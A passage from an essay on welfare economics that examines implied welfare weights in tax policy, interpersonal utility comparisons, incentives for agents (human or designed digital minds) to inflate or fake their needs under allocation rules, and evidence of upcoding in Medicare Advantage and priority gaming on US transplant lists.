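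Some of the implied weights would be odd value judgements. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, studied the tax plans of four parties in the 2002 election, from socialists to conservative-liberals. All four plans implied a higher weight for middle incomes than for the poor. The existing tax system's top rate was slightly above the rate that raises the most revenue, which implied a slightly negative weight for the highest earners, as if it were good in itself for them to have less. Jacobs and colleagues call these results "political weights" because the weights also reflect the pursuit of votes and a strong attachment to the status quo.

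*Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy* (Isaak and Jessen 2026) finds that, in the weights implicit in German tax policy, an extra euro for households in the poorest tenth counts about three times as much as one at the median. At low and middle incomes, couples get markedly higher weights than single people because tax cuts at those levels lead better-off couples, especially their second earners, to work less, which makes the cuts expensive. It would therefore be rash to infer that Germans care more about married people's comfort.

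The weights also depend on what a government believes about the costs of taxation. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) cites a calculation by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez about a top tax rate of 42.5 percent. If top earners' extra dollars count for almost nothing, this rate is best only if their incomes respond very strongly to taxes (an elasticity of 0.9). If the elasticity is 0.25, the same rate is best when an extra dollar for them has a weight of 0.72. Lockwood and Weinzierl find that American tax rates on high earners were so low between 1987 and 2010 that at least one of three common assumptions must be wrong: that policy reflects the public's values, that people estimated the costs of taxation at ordinary levels, or that the public gives the richest people's extra dollars little weight. They don't think the existing data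 can settle which.

Surveys suggest that policy does differ from people's values. Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, had about 4,000 Americans make choices that moved real money between people with different incomes. On average, participants treated a dollar for one person as worth 66 cents for someone earning half as much. By this measure, they favoured the poor three to six times as strongly as the tax schedule does. Rodemeier and Sun, in *Revealed Preference for Redistribution and the Role of Government*, also find that Americans vote for less redistribution than their own transfer choices imply. They attribute this to distrust of government spending among liberals and objections to coercion among conservatives. Someone who inferred welfare weights from these votes would therefore mistake an opinion about taxation for indifference to the poor.

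We can't infer the reason for a weight on dollars from the weight itself, even if it is accurate. As Capozza and Srinivasan point out, a utilitarian favours poor people because an extra dollar does them more good, while a believer in equal opportunity may favour them because more of them grew up disadvantaged. Both can arrive at the same weights. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) judge tax reforms by adding up gains and losses in money, using weights that express ideas of fairness directly and are separate from anyone's utility.

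### Changing Mona's scale

Suppose an economist multiplies all of Mona's welfare numbers by ten, as when converting centimetres to millimetres. She still has 44 units and feels the same as before. But her implied weight under the equal split drops from 0.41 to 0.041, because a smaller weight has to cancel the bigger numbers.

When Mona's conversion rate rises from 6 to 600, the arithmetic is the same whether she really gets ten times as much welfare from every share or somebody has only changed the scale. We can learn something from her lower weight about how the equal split treats her only if the change in her welfare is real.

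We can't tell from her choices which has happened, just as we couldn't tell from Ben's how much he got out of his housing. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains that even choices among gambles leave open the zero point and unit of a person's utility scale, which we can set separately for each person. He quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone ever discovering it. The hypothesis that somebody is such a utility monster fits the evidence as well as the hypothesis that they are ordinary, though the second is simpler.

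According to List, comparisons of welfare may still be possible. One solution is to assume that the same outward signs, such as facial expressions or brain activity, indicate the same welfare in everybody. Another is to stipulate that certain changes, such as going from deprivation to having as much as one could want, are worth the same to everybody.

Suppose we stipulate that going from nothing to all 132 units is an equal gain for Ben, Ana and Mona. Everyone's welfare is then √(*x*/132), so their conversion rates no longer differ. The equal split now has weights of 1, 1 and 1 and produces the largest total welfare. The division into 66, 44 and 22 has weights of 1.7, 1.4 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1, even though nobody's share has changed. But the stipulation also rules out the utility monster by definition, and that is a lot to settle by choosing a scale.

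So the implied weights can't show that a division rests on a welfare comparison, because they mean something only to people who have already put everyone's welfare on a common scale.

### Holding the weights fixed

Even if we all agree on the scale and the original rates of 2, 3 and 6 are facts, it doesn't follow that an agency used weights to choose its division. The division drawn from a hat also implied weights, although it was chosen at random.

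The earlier check for hidden welfare comparisons, changing one person's rate, helps here too. An official who believed in weights of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.41 would keep them if Mona's rate rose to 600. The shares that maximise the weighted sum are proportional to *w*²*k*, so he would give Ben and Ana 1.3 units each and Mona 129.4, making her a utility monster again. An agency committed to equal shares would still give everybody 44, and an economist who described it as maximising a weighted sum would have to cut Mona's weight to 0.04 for the description to stay true.

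The economist could answer that the agency was following a formula all along, in which each person's weight is 1/√*k*. An official could follow that formula by measuring Mona's rate and calculating her weight. Because *w*²*k* always equals 1, the rate cancels and she gets 44 units. But the agency reaches the same shares by dividing 132 by 3, without using anyone's rate, so an error in measuring a rate could not affect the shares. By contrast, an agency that scales shares by 1/*k* needs the rates.

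### What supporters of equal shares have to accept

Someone may still think that Ben's 2 and Mona's 600 are facts on a common scale. If the agency moved one unit from Ben to Mona, he would lose about 0.11 of welfare and she would gain about 1.8. A supporter of equal shares who believes these numbers has to accept that the agency should refuse a gain seventeen times as large as the loss. The supporter needs a moral justification for this, perhaps that Ben is entitled to an equal share however much someone else could benefit from it. Saying that the agency counts only units isn't enough, because the supporter knows how those units affect welfare.

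The implied weights are a poor guide to how well a rule treats people, however. If Ben's rate is 0.02, equal shares give him a welfare of 0.9 and Ana 11.5, yet his weight is 7.1, twelve times hers, which makes the agency appear to favor him strongly. His weight is high only because an extra unit adds so little to his welfare. Anyone who thinks Ben has a complaint should base it on his low welfare.

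Few people can avoid this reply by rejecting all comparisons of welfare between people. In List's everyday example, a cook drops a Marmite dish because one guest finds it revolting and another would only mildly miss it. Someone who accepts that sort of judgement can't dismiss Chappell's tortured creature by saying that nobody can compare its suffering with a human's mild discomfort.

So not every resource rule assumes a welfare comparison. An agency can choose and carry out an equal split, or put weights on food and housing, without comparing people's welfare. But if welfare is comparable, an efficient division gives up some people's gains to spare others a loss, and supporters of the division have to defend that trade-off even if the agency never measured it.

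## Agents that make themselves needier

So far, the agency has taken each person's conversion rate *k* as given, but some agents could change theirs. A person can let a bad back get worse. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a machine with versatile enough arms and fingers could in principle rewrite its own source code. Lowering its own rate would usually be a mistake for an agent, although it seems to have an obvious reason to do so under a rule that gives larger shares to those with lower rates.

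### Halving one's own rate

Suppose the agency equalises welfare and Ben halves his rate from 2 to 1. His share rises from 66 units to 88, with 15 of the extra units coming from Ana and 7 from Mona. But each unit now does him half as much good. His welfare depends on his rate times his share, which falls from 132 to 88, so his welfare drops from 11.5 to 9.4.

The same thing happens whatever the numbers are. Under this rule everyone has the same welfare, so Ben can't become better off unless Ana and Mona do too. Each person's *k* times *x* equals 132 divided by the sum of 1/*k* over all three people. Lowering anyone's rate raises that sum, which lowers everyone's welfare.

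But Ben shares the damage with everyone else, so in a large population his own loss is tiny. In a population of a million people who all have a rate of 2 and 66 units, if Ben halves his rate, his share rises to almost exactly 132 units and his *k* times *x* falls from 132 to 131.9999. His own welfare still gives him no reason to do this, but almost any other reason would be enough. He also has very little reason to become less needy. If painful exercises would double his rate, he would end up with half as many units and almost the same welfare.

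The table shows how Ben does at three different rates under each rule, with Ana and Mona at 3 and 6.

| Rule | Ben's rate is 1 | Ben's rate is 2 | Ben's rate is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 13.2 units, welfare 3.6 | 24 units, welfare 6.9 | 40.6 units, welfare 12.7 |
| Equal shares | 44 units, welfare 6.6 | 44 units, welfare 9.4 | 44 units, welfare 13.3 |
| Equal welfare | 88 units, welfare 9.4 | 66 units, welfare 11.5 | 44 units, welfare 13.3 |

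A rule that maximises total welfare rewards the opposite change. If Ben doubles his rate, he gets 17 more units and gets more out of each one. Whether he wants units or welfare, he should keep raising it until he becomes Nozick's monster. Ana and Mona can respond by doubling their own rates, which restores the original shares and leaves all three better off than at the start. Under equal shares, nobody gets extra units by changing their rate in either direction, but Ben still has a good reason to raise his, and he keeps the whole benefit.

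### When a lower rate pays

Ben can do much better by lying. If he tells the agency that his rate is 1 when it is really 2, he gets 88 units, his *k* times *x* is 176 and his welfare is 13.3. Ana's and Mona's welfare drops to 9.4 each. If he claims a rate of 0.02 instead, he gets 130.7 units and a welfare of 16.2, and theirs drops to 1.6 each.

He can get the same 176 without lying if he actually lowers his rate for the assessment and raises it again once the agency has paid. The drawback is the time he spends at the lower rate. If he uses his 88 units evenly over a year, he gains overall as long as he spends less than about 46 percent of the year at a rate of 1. Few people could do this with their bodies, but software might switch back in seconds.

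Ben may also want units for something the agency doesn't measure. Suppose it measures his comfort, but he cares about planting trees, at one unit per tree. He may gladly give up some comfort to plant 88 trees instead of 66. Louis, with his plovers' eggs, was a little like this. If the agency measured progress towards people's goals instead, Ben could double the number of trees he is aiming for, so that each unit adds half as much to his score. If he wants trees and not a high score, he loses nothing by doing this. Everitt and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that highly intelligent systems might switch to goals that are easier to achieve. Under an equal-welfare rule, such a system would get fewer units.

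Someone else may lower an agent's rate and leave the agent to bear the effects. Suppose a company builds Ben, controls his account and can choose his rate. It builds him with a rate of 1, keeps 22 of his 88 units and passes on the other 66, which gives Ben a welfare of only 8.1. Shulman and Bostrom observe that there may be no obvious default design for a digital mind, so programmers have to choose its preferences. The company would be tempted to choose whichever preferences bring in the most units.

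If the agency maximised total welfare, the company would want a mind that turns resources into welfare efficiently and always benefits from more. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. That mind would be no use to the company, because its wish has already come true and so it has no claim to any resources. A mind that thinks faster when it has more hardware would be much better. Shulman and Bostrom expect such a mind to gain subjective years of life almost in proportion to what it spends, at least until it approaches the limits of the technology.

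Companies could end up with very needy agents without planning to. *What to Maximize If You Must* proves that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's real payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how the opponents respond. Evolution therefore doesn't weed out such distortions. The same logic could apply if companies kept their most profitable designs and scrapped the rest.

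Some people make themselves needier because they want the new condition for itself. A violinist may train her ear until she can't bear to play a cheap instrument, and be glad that she did. Under equal shares, Ben loses 2.7 points of welfare if he halves his rate. If the agency equalises welfare, he, Ana and Mona each lose 2.1, and if it did so among a million people, he would lose almost nothing. Because others would share the loss, people would make such changes more readily, even with no thought of gaining extra resources. Among humans this may well be more common than deliberate manipulation.

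Finally, an agent can gain by actually becoming needier if the agency gets its formula wrong. Suppose officials make shares proportional to 1/*k*² instead of 1/*k*. Mona gets 9.4 units at her usual rate of 6. If she lowers that rate to 3, she gets 31.1 units, and her welfare rises from 7.5 to 9.7.

A cut-off can have the same effect. Suppose the agency gives 12 units to anyone with a rate below 3 and then splits the rest equally. At a rate of 3, Ana gets 40 units. At 2.9 she gets 48, so damaging herself slightly leaves her better off. Welfare systems that pay by category have a similar problem. *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009) discusses the alternative of a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes whatever their cause. One advantage is that some versions give families no reason to split up to get larger payments.

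### When everyone does it

If Ben, Ana and Mona all halve their rates, the ratios between the rates stay the same, and so do the shares of 66, 44 and 22. But everyone's welfare falls from 11.5 to 8.1.

They could easily be drawn into this. Suppose each unit also gives its holder a tenth of a point of influence, which the agency doesn't measure. If Ben alone halves his rate, he loses 2.1 points of welfare and gains 2.2 points of influence. Ana and Mona would each do better by halving too, whatever the other two do. But if all three halve their rates, nobody gains any influence and each loses 3.4 points of welfare. The next halving is even more tempting, because Ben would lose only 1.5 points of welfare.

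If they only lie about their rates, nobody's real rate falls, but each has a reason to claim a lower rate than before. If the agency accepts no claim below 1, all three claim 1, whatever they expect the others to do, and each gets 44 units. The officials still think they are equalising welfare, but they have adopted the equal split.

### Lying about preferences in a bargain

Economists have found a very similar result in bargaining. The best-known rule for settling a bargain, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together the two people's gains compared with having no deal and picks the division with the largest product. Suppose Ana and Ben are splitting 132 units and get nothing if they don't agree. If both have the usual square-root formula, each gets 66 units, whatever their rates are. Halving Ben's rate shrinks the product by the same proportion for every division, so the same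 division still has the largest product.

The shape of a person's utility affects their share. Suppose Ana's utility rises in a straight line with her share, which makes her indifferent to fair gambles, while Ben's rises with the square root of his, which makes him cautious. If Ben gets *x* of the 132 units, the product of their utilities is √*x*(132 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 44, so Ben gets 44 units and Ana gets 88. If Ben convinces everyone that his utility also rises in a straight line, he gets 66.

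Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two people who split a single good by Nash's rule, where neither can claim to enjoy risk. They proved that, whatever the other person says, each does best to tell this sort of lie and claim to be indifferent to risk. When both do so, they split the good equally.

The result depends heavily on what people may claim. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) lets people claim to love risk as well. If the two claims together make gambling look better than some of the available splits, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Neither person then has a single best lie, and many results are stable. Ben could end up with anything from 33 to 66 units, since every division in that range is at least as good for both of them as the coin toss. Whoever commits to a claim first can choose among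 these divisions, so Ben would get 66 units if he committed first and 33 if Ana did.

An agent that can rewrite its preferences, and prove that it has done so, can gain by doing it first. Suppose Ben changes himself so that fewer than 100 units would be worthless to him. Ana can then get at most 32, and she may accept them because otherwise she gets nothing. If she has made the same change to herself, no deal suits both of them and neither gets anything.

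With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they like. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 11 units of food and 11 of housing by Nash's rule. Ana values a unit of food as much as three of housing, and Ben has the opposite tastes. If both tell the truth, Ana gets all the food and Ben all the housing. But if Ana knows that Ben will be honest, she can pretend to like housing almost as much as he does. She then gets all the food and 3.7 units of housing, leaving Ben with 7.3.

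Ben can protect himself by claiming to value the two goods equally. Nash's rule always gives each person at least half of what they claim the whole stock is worth to them. For Ben, that would be at least 11 units, in any mix of the two goods. Ana can then get at most 11 units, and the 11 she likes best make up the entire supply of food. If she also claims to value the goods equally, neither can gain by changing their claim, and they can settle on the division they both really want.

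That division is also what they would have reached by trading from equal budgets. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that for a family of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, any result of an equal-budget market with people's true preferences is also a stable result when two people lie. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* proves the same for any number of people under a rule that scales everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and maximises the total.

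So lying can turn a welfare rule into something close to Dworkin's auction. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the 1981 result to any number of people who start out owning different amounts. Lying can then lead to the market result for those unequal holdings, so these theorems don't show that equal budgets are fair. They are also about the preferences people report. Someone who misstates a preference keeps the real one and can enjoy the proceeds, but an agent that has actually changed its preferences has to live with the new ones.

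### Checking claims and paying in kind

Audits work against faked need if the penalties are high enough. If the agency only moves a caught liar back to 66 units, Ben loses nothing by lying. If caught liars get nothing, claiming a rate of 1 is a bad bet for him once the chance of getting caught is above 13 percent. Claiming 0.02 brings in more, so the chance has to be above 29 percent to make that a bad bet. Surprise audits throughout the year would also catch some people who had reversed a change after receiving their units.

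But if Ben's rate really is 1, an honest auditor will confirm it, however it got that way. The same is true of an agent that a company built to be needy. An auditor might be able to read the agent's code, which isn't possible with Ben, but would still have to judge how much welfare the code produces.

Giving help in kind instead of cash can discourage people from faking needs or creating them. Roemer and Trannoy give an example in which a health ministry has $3,000 per person and wants rich and poor people who take equally good care of themselves to live equally long. Its best policy is to spend $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis, which only the poor catch, and $686 on each case of cancer. Treatment depends only on the diagnosis, so doctors don't need to ask whether patients are poor or how they have lived. Some people might risk tuberculosis for $13,027 in cash, but probably no one would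 catch it deliberately to get the treatment.

This defence is weaker when healthy people want the same thing. If the agency gives Ben fuel because he feels the cold, he can spend his own fuel money on something else. Digital minds would mostly need hardware and electricity, which are useful for nearly everything. A mind that got extra hardware to relieve its distress could use that hardware to think faster, or its owner could rent it out.

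### Fixing payments in advance

The agency could record everyone's rate on a set date and use those rates from then on. If Ben halves his rate afterwards, he still gets 66 units, and his welfare drops to 8.1. He also gains nothing by faking a lower rate or changing it temporarily. But he gets no extra help if he falls ill. If people know the date beforehand, they can lower their rates just before it and get extra units for the rest of their lives.

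A newly built agent has no earlier rate for the agency to use, because its first rate is the one its maker chose. The agency could treat all new agents as if they had the average rate. That would remove the maker's incentive, but it would ignore the agents' needs just as an equal split does.

A baseline also gives little protection when people bargain over what to add to it. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows this for Nash's rule and two others. Suppose Ana and Ben can earn 40 units each on their own or 132 together. If Ben convinces a mediator that he hates joint work so much that he would need at least 91 units to do it, Ana gets at most 41. That is still above her baseline, so she may think she has a good deal. Anyone who knows the other's preferences can lie like this to get almost any result that leaves both better off than the baseline.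 If both try it, they usually reach no deal, and each earns 40.

Dworkin's insurance also fixes the payout in advance, so Ben can gain by acquiring his condition but not by making it worse. The agency could refuse to pay if he acquired it on purpose, as insurers refuse to pay owners who burn down their own houses.

But insurance works only if luck determines who needs it. If one person in three has the condition, everyone must contribute 4 units to provide 12 units of cover. If companies build the condition into their products and two in three have it, the contribution rises to 8. A company that knows what it is about to build faces no risk and is choosing to collect the payout. And if the average buyer were risk-tolerant enough to want more units for efficient converters than for poor ones, the company would build efficient converters instead.

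### Asking who chose the condition

Roemer's approach to equal opportunity protects against this differently, because the agency can pay the same amount to everyone of the same type, meaning everyone in the same circumstances. Suppose Ben's, Ana's and Mona's types each contain a thousand people, and the agency sets payments by the typical rate in each type. If Ben alone halves his rate, the typical rate for his type doesn't change, so he still gets 66 units. The approach attributes differences within a type to effort, so Ben will be treated as if he hadn't tried very hard. Roemer admits that the method can't distinguish effort from luck. If Ben's rate fell because of an accident that the agency hadn't listed as a circumstance, the drop would also be counted as a lack of effort.

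The protection disappears if a whole type changes together. Suppose one factory makes all thousand agents of Ben's type, and the manufacturer lowers their rate from 2 to 1. Roemer compensates people for belonging to a disadvantaged type because no individual is responsible for the type's characteristics. These agents aren't responsible for theirs, so each gets 88 units. If the manufacturer controls their accounts, it has another 22,000 units to spend.

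Under Arneson's rule, chosen changes earn no compensation, so Ben gets 66 units whatever he does to himself. But to apply the rule, the agency has to find out whether he changed himself. Someone whose back gets worse because he skipped his exercises may look exactly like someone who was unlucky. Two agents could also agree to alter each other, so that each could truthfully say it had not altered itself.

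An agent that somebody else designed to be needy did not choose its needs, so on Arneson's rule it has a full claim. Denying that claim because its maker was greedy would punish the wrong party. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. On that principle, an agent that suffers because of its design matters as much as a person who suffers because of a disease.

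A better approach is to make the maker supply the extra resources a needier agent requires. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could have a baby every few minutes, the law might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to cover their children's needs, and that similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds. Suppose a company wants to build Ben with a rate of 1 instead of 2. The agency would have given him 66 units at a rate of 2, but at a rate of 1 he needs 132 to reach a welfare of 11.5, so the company has to provide the other 66. If it wants a rate of 0.02, the bond is 6,534 units. Ana and Mona keep their 44 and 22 units in either case, and the company has little to gain by making Ben needier.

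This is the most promising of the defences for designed agents, but the agency still has to decide why 2 is the normal rate, and no fact about a new kind of mind determines the answer. It could avoid the question by making the company pay for all of Ben's needs, but then it would have to explain why it doesn't also charge parents who knew that their child might inherit haemophilia. The company also has to pay a bond before the agent exists. If it builds Ben without one and then goes bankrupt, he still has a rate of 1, and any extra units have to come from Ana and Mona.

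## Evidence from health care on payment by measured need

Insurers and hospitals have worked for decades under rules that pay more for patients with greater measured need, and researchers have studied how they respond. For a patient with weak kidneys, an insurer can record need by searching old files for a kidney diagnosis, a hospital can signal need by choosing a treatment that the rule accepts as proof of a severe case, or somebody can create need by letting the kidneys get worse. Only creating need corresponds to Ben halving his own rate, while recording a disease the patient doesn't have corresponds to Ben lying about it.

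### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. By 2025, 55 percent of those eligible had joined a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, based on the member's risk score. The score, and the payment with it, rises with the number and seriousness of the diagnoses on file. Traditional Medicare pays for most services individually, so doctors have much less reason to record every diagnosis.

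Average scores in traditional Medicare and private plans can differ just because different people join them. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoid this problem by looking at the average score of all Medicare members in a county. When residents move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average health of the county's members stays the same. If their average score rises, the likely reason is that private plans record more for the same people. For example, if private plans raised scores by 10 percent and a tenth of members switched, the county's average would rise by about 1 percent. Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans have scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. The gap is larger where insurers and doctors are more closely integrated, presumably because those insurers can more easily influence what doctors record.

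The latest official estimate falls within that range. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, puts private plans' scores in 2024 about 14 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and projects a gap of about 10 percent for 2026. The law requires the government to cut the scores by at least 5.9 percent. They are still about 4 percent too high after the cut, which costs $22 billion. The total overpayment for 2026 is $76 billion, or 14 percent more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Most of the rest arises because private plans tend to attract people who need less care than their scores predict, which is unrelated to recording.

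The extra diagnoses needn't be false. Suppose ten patients have the same disease. Five have severe cases, which add $6,000 each to the cost of care, and five have mild cases, which add $1,000 each. If doctors in traditional Medicare record only the severe cases, officials who study their records will set the payment for the disease at about $6,000. A private insurer that records all ten cases then collects about $60,000 for patients who cost an extra $35,000, and an auditor will find nothing wrong. MedPAC lists both more thorough records and fraud among the causes of the extra diagnoses, and says that the available data often aren't enough to tell them apart.

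There is little sign that members of private plans became sicker. In survey data for 2006 to 2011, their health risk stayed at about 96 percent of the level in traditional Medicare, while their recorded scores rose faster every year. Insurers' methods also suggest that scores rose because insurers recorded more diagnoses. According to Arnold Ventures (2026), about half the gap comes from health risk assessments, in which someone asks members about their health, and from chart reviews, in which staff search medical records for diagnoses not yet submitted for payment. Fiedler (2026) cites an estimate that chart reviews with no link to a medical visit raised average scores by 1.8 percent as of 2021.

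Insurers dispute the size of the gap. In *MedPAC*, a memo for a group that promotes Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026) cites an analysis that puts the gap at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The analysis is by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare. If the gap is that small, the overpayment from coding is much less than $22 billion. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center have defended the commission's method against what they regard as an advocacy campaign. Geruso and Layton's separate estimate, though from earlier years, also makes a figure as low as 2 percent hard to accept.

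The extra money doesn't go only to the patients whose diagnoses brought it in. Insurers receive an average of $2,660 a year per member for extra benefits. MedPAC reports that they spend most of it on benefits such as dental care, lower charges and cheaper drug cover, and about a tenth on administration and profit. Healthy members can use these benefits too. Everyone in Medicare, including people in traditional Medicare, helps to pay for them, because the whole $76 billion overpayment adds about $175 a year to each person's premiums. It is as if a company inflated Ben's needs score, charged Ana and Mona for the difference and shared the proceeds among its customers.

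Insurers that record diagnoses aggressively gain the most. At eight of them, scores in 2024 were more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare, while 16 percent of members were in plans that recorded too little to make up for the 5.9 percent cut. Because the cut is the same for every insurer, it penalises those that record less aggressively. Scott Sarran, one of the commissioners, said that plans must record diagnoses aggressively to stay competitive, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts*.

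A new scoring formula, V28, has had more success. The government phased it in between 2024 and 2026 to make payments less sensitive to differences in recording. For example, it pays the same for diabetes with or without chronic complications, so insurers no longer gain by choosing the more serious code. MedPAC estimates that V28 narrowed the gap by 2.9 percentage points a year. According to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, the commission lowered its estimate of the 2025 gap from 16.4 to 12.5 percent after it had the first year of data under the new formula. Members' extra benefits didn't shrink much, and the payments that fund them reached a record high in 2026.

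But a formula that responds less to recorded need may also respond less to real need, and some commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that hurts careful insurers as well as aggressive ones. In early 2026, the government proposed a narrower remedy: to stop paying for diagnoses that appear only in a chart review and not in the record of any visit. Fiedler points out that the government's estimate of the effect seems to assume that insurers would recover only a small part of the lost diagnoses in other ways. The government also delayed a further update of the formula to give insurers more time to adjust to V28, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*.

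### Intensive care and the liver list

The US waiting list for livers was supposed to put the sickest patients first, and until 2002 it ranked patients in intensive care above everyone else. A hospital could therefore move a patient up the list by moving them to intensive care. In one notorious case in Chicago, patients whom a hospital had listed as being in intensive care reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. On 1 March 2002, the network that runs the list stopped counting intensive care and began ranking patients by a score from three blood tests.

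Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compares the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 percent, although recipients were slightly sicker on average. To check that the old rule was responsible, Snyder uses the fact that hospitals compete for livers mainly within 50 local areas. In 23 of these areas, only one hospital did transplants, so it had much less reason to push its patients up the list.

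| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one hospital | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Sickness score of those recipients, areas with one hospital | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Sickness score of those recipients, areas with several | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Where hospitals competed, intensive care fell by almost half, and the patients who still received it were much sicker than before. This is good evidence that hospitals had been using intensive care as a signal. Snyder doesn't claim to prove that competition caused it, since areas with several hospitals may differ in other ways.

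The signalling doesn't seem to have changed who got the livers. If hospitals had been pushing healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, the average recipient should have become noticeably sicker after the reform in areas with several hospitals, compared with areas with only one, but Snyder finds no difference. Each hospital apparently moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, and these moves cancelled out, much as the shares stayed the same when Ben, Ana and Mona all halved their rates. The hospitals still used a lot of intensive care that patients didn't need, and a hospital that refused to take part would have risked losing livers to its rivals.

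An earlier reform of the heart list had a similar effect. Snyder describes a study of a 1999 change that made the top priority level less subjective. Before the change, patients in areas with more transplant hospitals were more likely to have top priority when they received a heart, but that association disappeared afterwards.

### Heart pumps after 2018

In October 2018 the network replaced the heart list's three priority levels with six. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* explains that the old top level had come to include patients of very different urgency. The new rules ranked patients largely by the device keeping them alive. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* describes how they favoured patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, or on a balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the main artery.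 Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump, who could wait at home, moved down in priority. Simulations of the new rules had assumed that hospitals would keep treating patients as before.

The best comparison comes from *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020), which covers 384 patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. In seven US transplant hospitals, the share of patients who received a temporary device rose from 25.4 percent in the year before the change to 42.6 percent in the year after. In seven other units, either in Canada or in US hospitals that did no transplants, the share stayed at about 24 percent. If doctors had simply come to favor the devices, use should have risen in both groups. The sample is small, so the true increase could be considerably smaller or larger.

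National data show the same pattern. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared 1,567 patients who joined the list in the first winter and spring under the new rules with 1,606 from the same months a year earlier. The share on balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points, and the share on low doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat fell by 18 points. Ran, Chung and Anderson (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, used data from a longer period and estimated that 7 percent of patients would have qualified for the top two levels if hospitals had treated them as before. Hospitals actually listed 25.5 percent at those levels, and the share was significantly higher than expected at 91 of the 96 hospitals.

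A hospital that uses more devices isn't necessarily gaming the list, because a device can save a patient's life as well as raise their priority. The clearest evidence of signalling involves patients whom these devices don't generally help: those with stiff or abnormally thick heart muscle, or with heart defects from birth. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* finds that most of these patients joined the list at the fourth level but tended to be at the second by the time of their transplant, apparently because they had received balloon pumps. They waited less time than similar patients had before 2018, and their short-term results were no worse. Their need may well have been real, and their doctors may have used the pump because the rules offered no better way to show it.

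Hospitals can also ask for an exception if they think a patient's need is more urgent than the rules imply. The 2018 rules were supposed to make exceptions rarer, but exceptions now account for about 30 to 40 percent of listings, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, and reviewers approve more than 95 percent of requests. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that patients with exceptions at the top two levels were less likely to die waiting than those who met the standard criteria, while those with exceptions at the next two levels were more likely to.

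Many patients still did better after 2018. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares urgent patients who were not on ECMO in the four years or so before and after the change. The share on balloon pumps rose from 12 to 42 percent, the typical wait fell from 71 days to 19, and deaths on the list fell from 19 to 7 percent. Some of the improvement may come from other changes, such as sharing hearts over longer distances, and the new priority levels don't cover quite the same kinds of patients as the old ones. But the new list may have worked better than the old one even with widespread signalling.

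OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023) proposes requiring hospitals to show that drugs have failed before a balloon pump or similar device qualifies a patient for the second level. The proposal covers similar devices because a rule about balloon pumps alone would encourage hospitals to switch to them. That concern was reasonable, since *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices* (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2024 the share of recipients on a balloon pump fell from 37.8 to 23.5 percent, while the share on an Impella, a tiny pump that doctors thread into the heart, rose from 4.2 to 35.3 percent. OPTN announced that its board approved the requirement in December 2023 without a starting date, so the 2024 figures are weak evidence of whether it works.

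### Why patients' real needs changed so little

None of these studies shows anyone making patients sicker to raise their priority. The closest case is implanting an unnecessary heart pump, which can cause complications that need treatment. But survival 90 days after a transplant was about 95 percent in both 2019 and 2024, so there is no sign of widespread lasting harm among those who received a heart.

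Insurers and hospitals could make patients' measured need look greater without making them sicker. A Medicare insurer that recorded a disease collected the extra payment and spent nothing on treating it, whereas one that let a member become ill would have had to pay for the care. Ben gained more from lying about his rate than from lowering it for the same reason. A transplant hospital could move a patient up the list by using an intensive care bed or a pump. A patient it made sicker might have died before a heart or liver arrived, and doctors also don't want to harm their patients.

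Patients had little control over any of this. Insurers and hospitals acted for them, with their own money and reputations at stake, and no patient could change his or her own needs and restore them after the payment. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often agents with that ability would use it. They are better evidence about companies that control the agents they make claims for, although such a company might not have to bear the cost of the needs it created.

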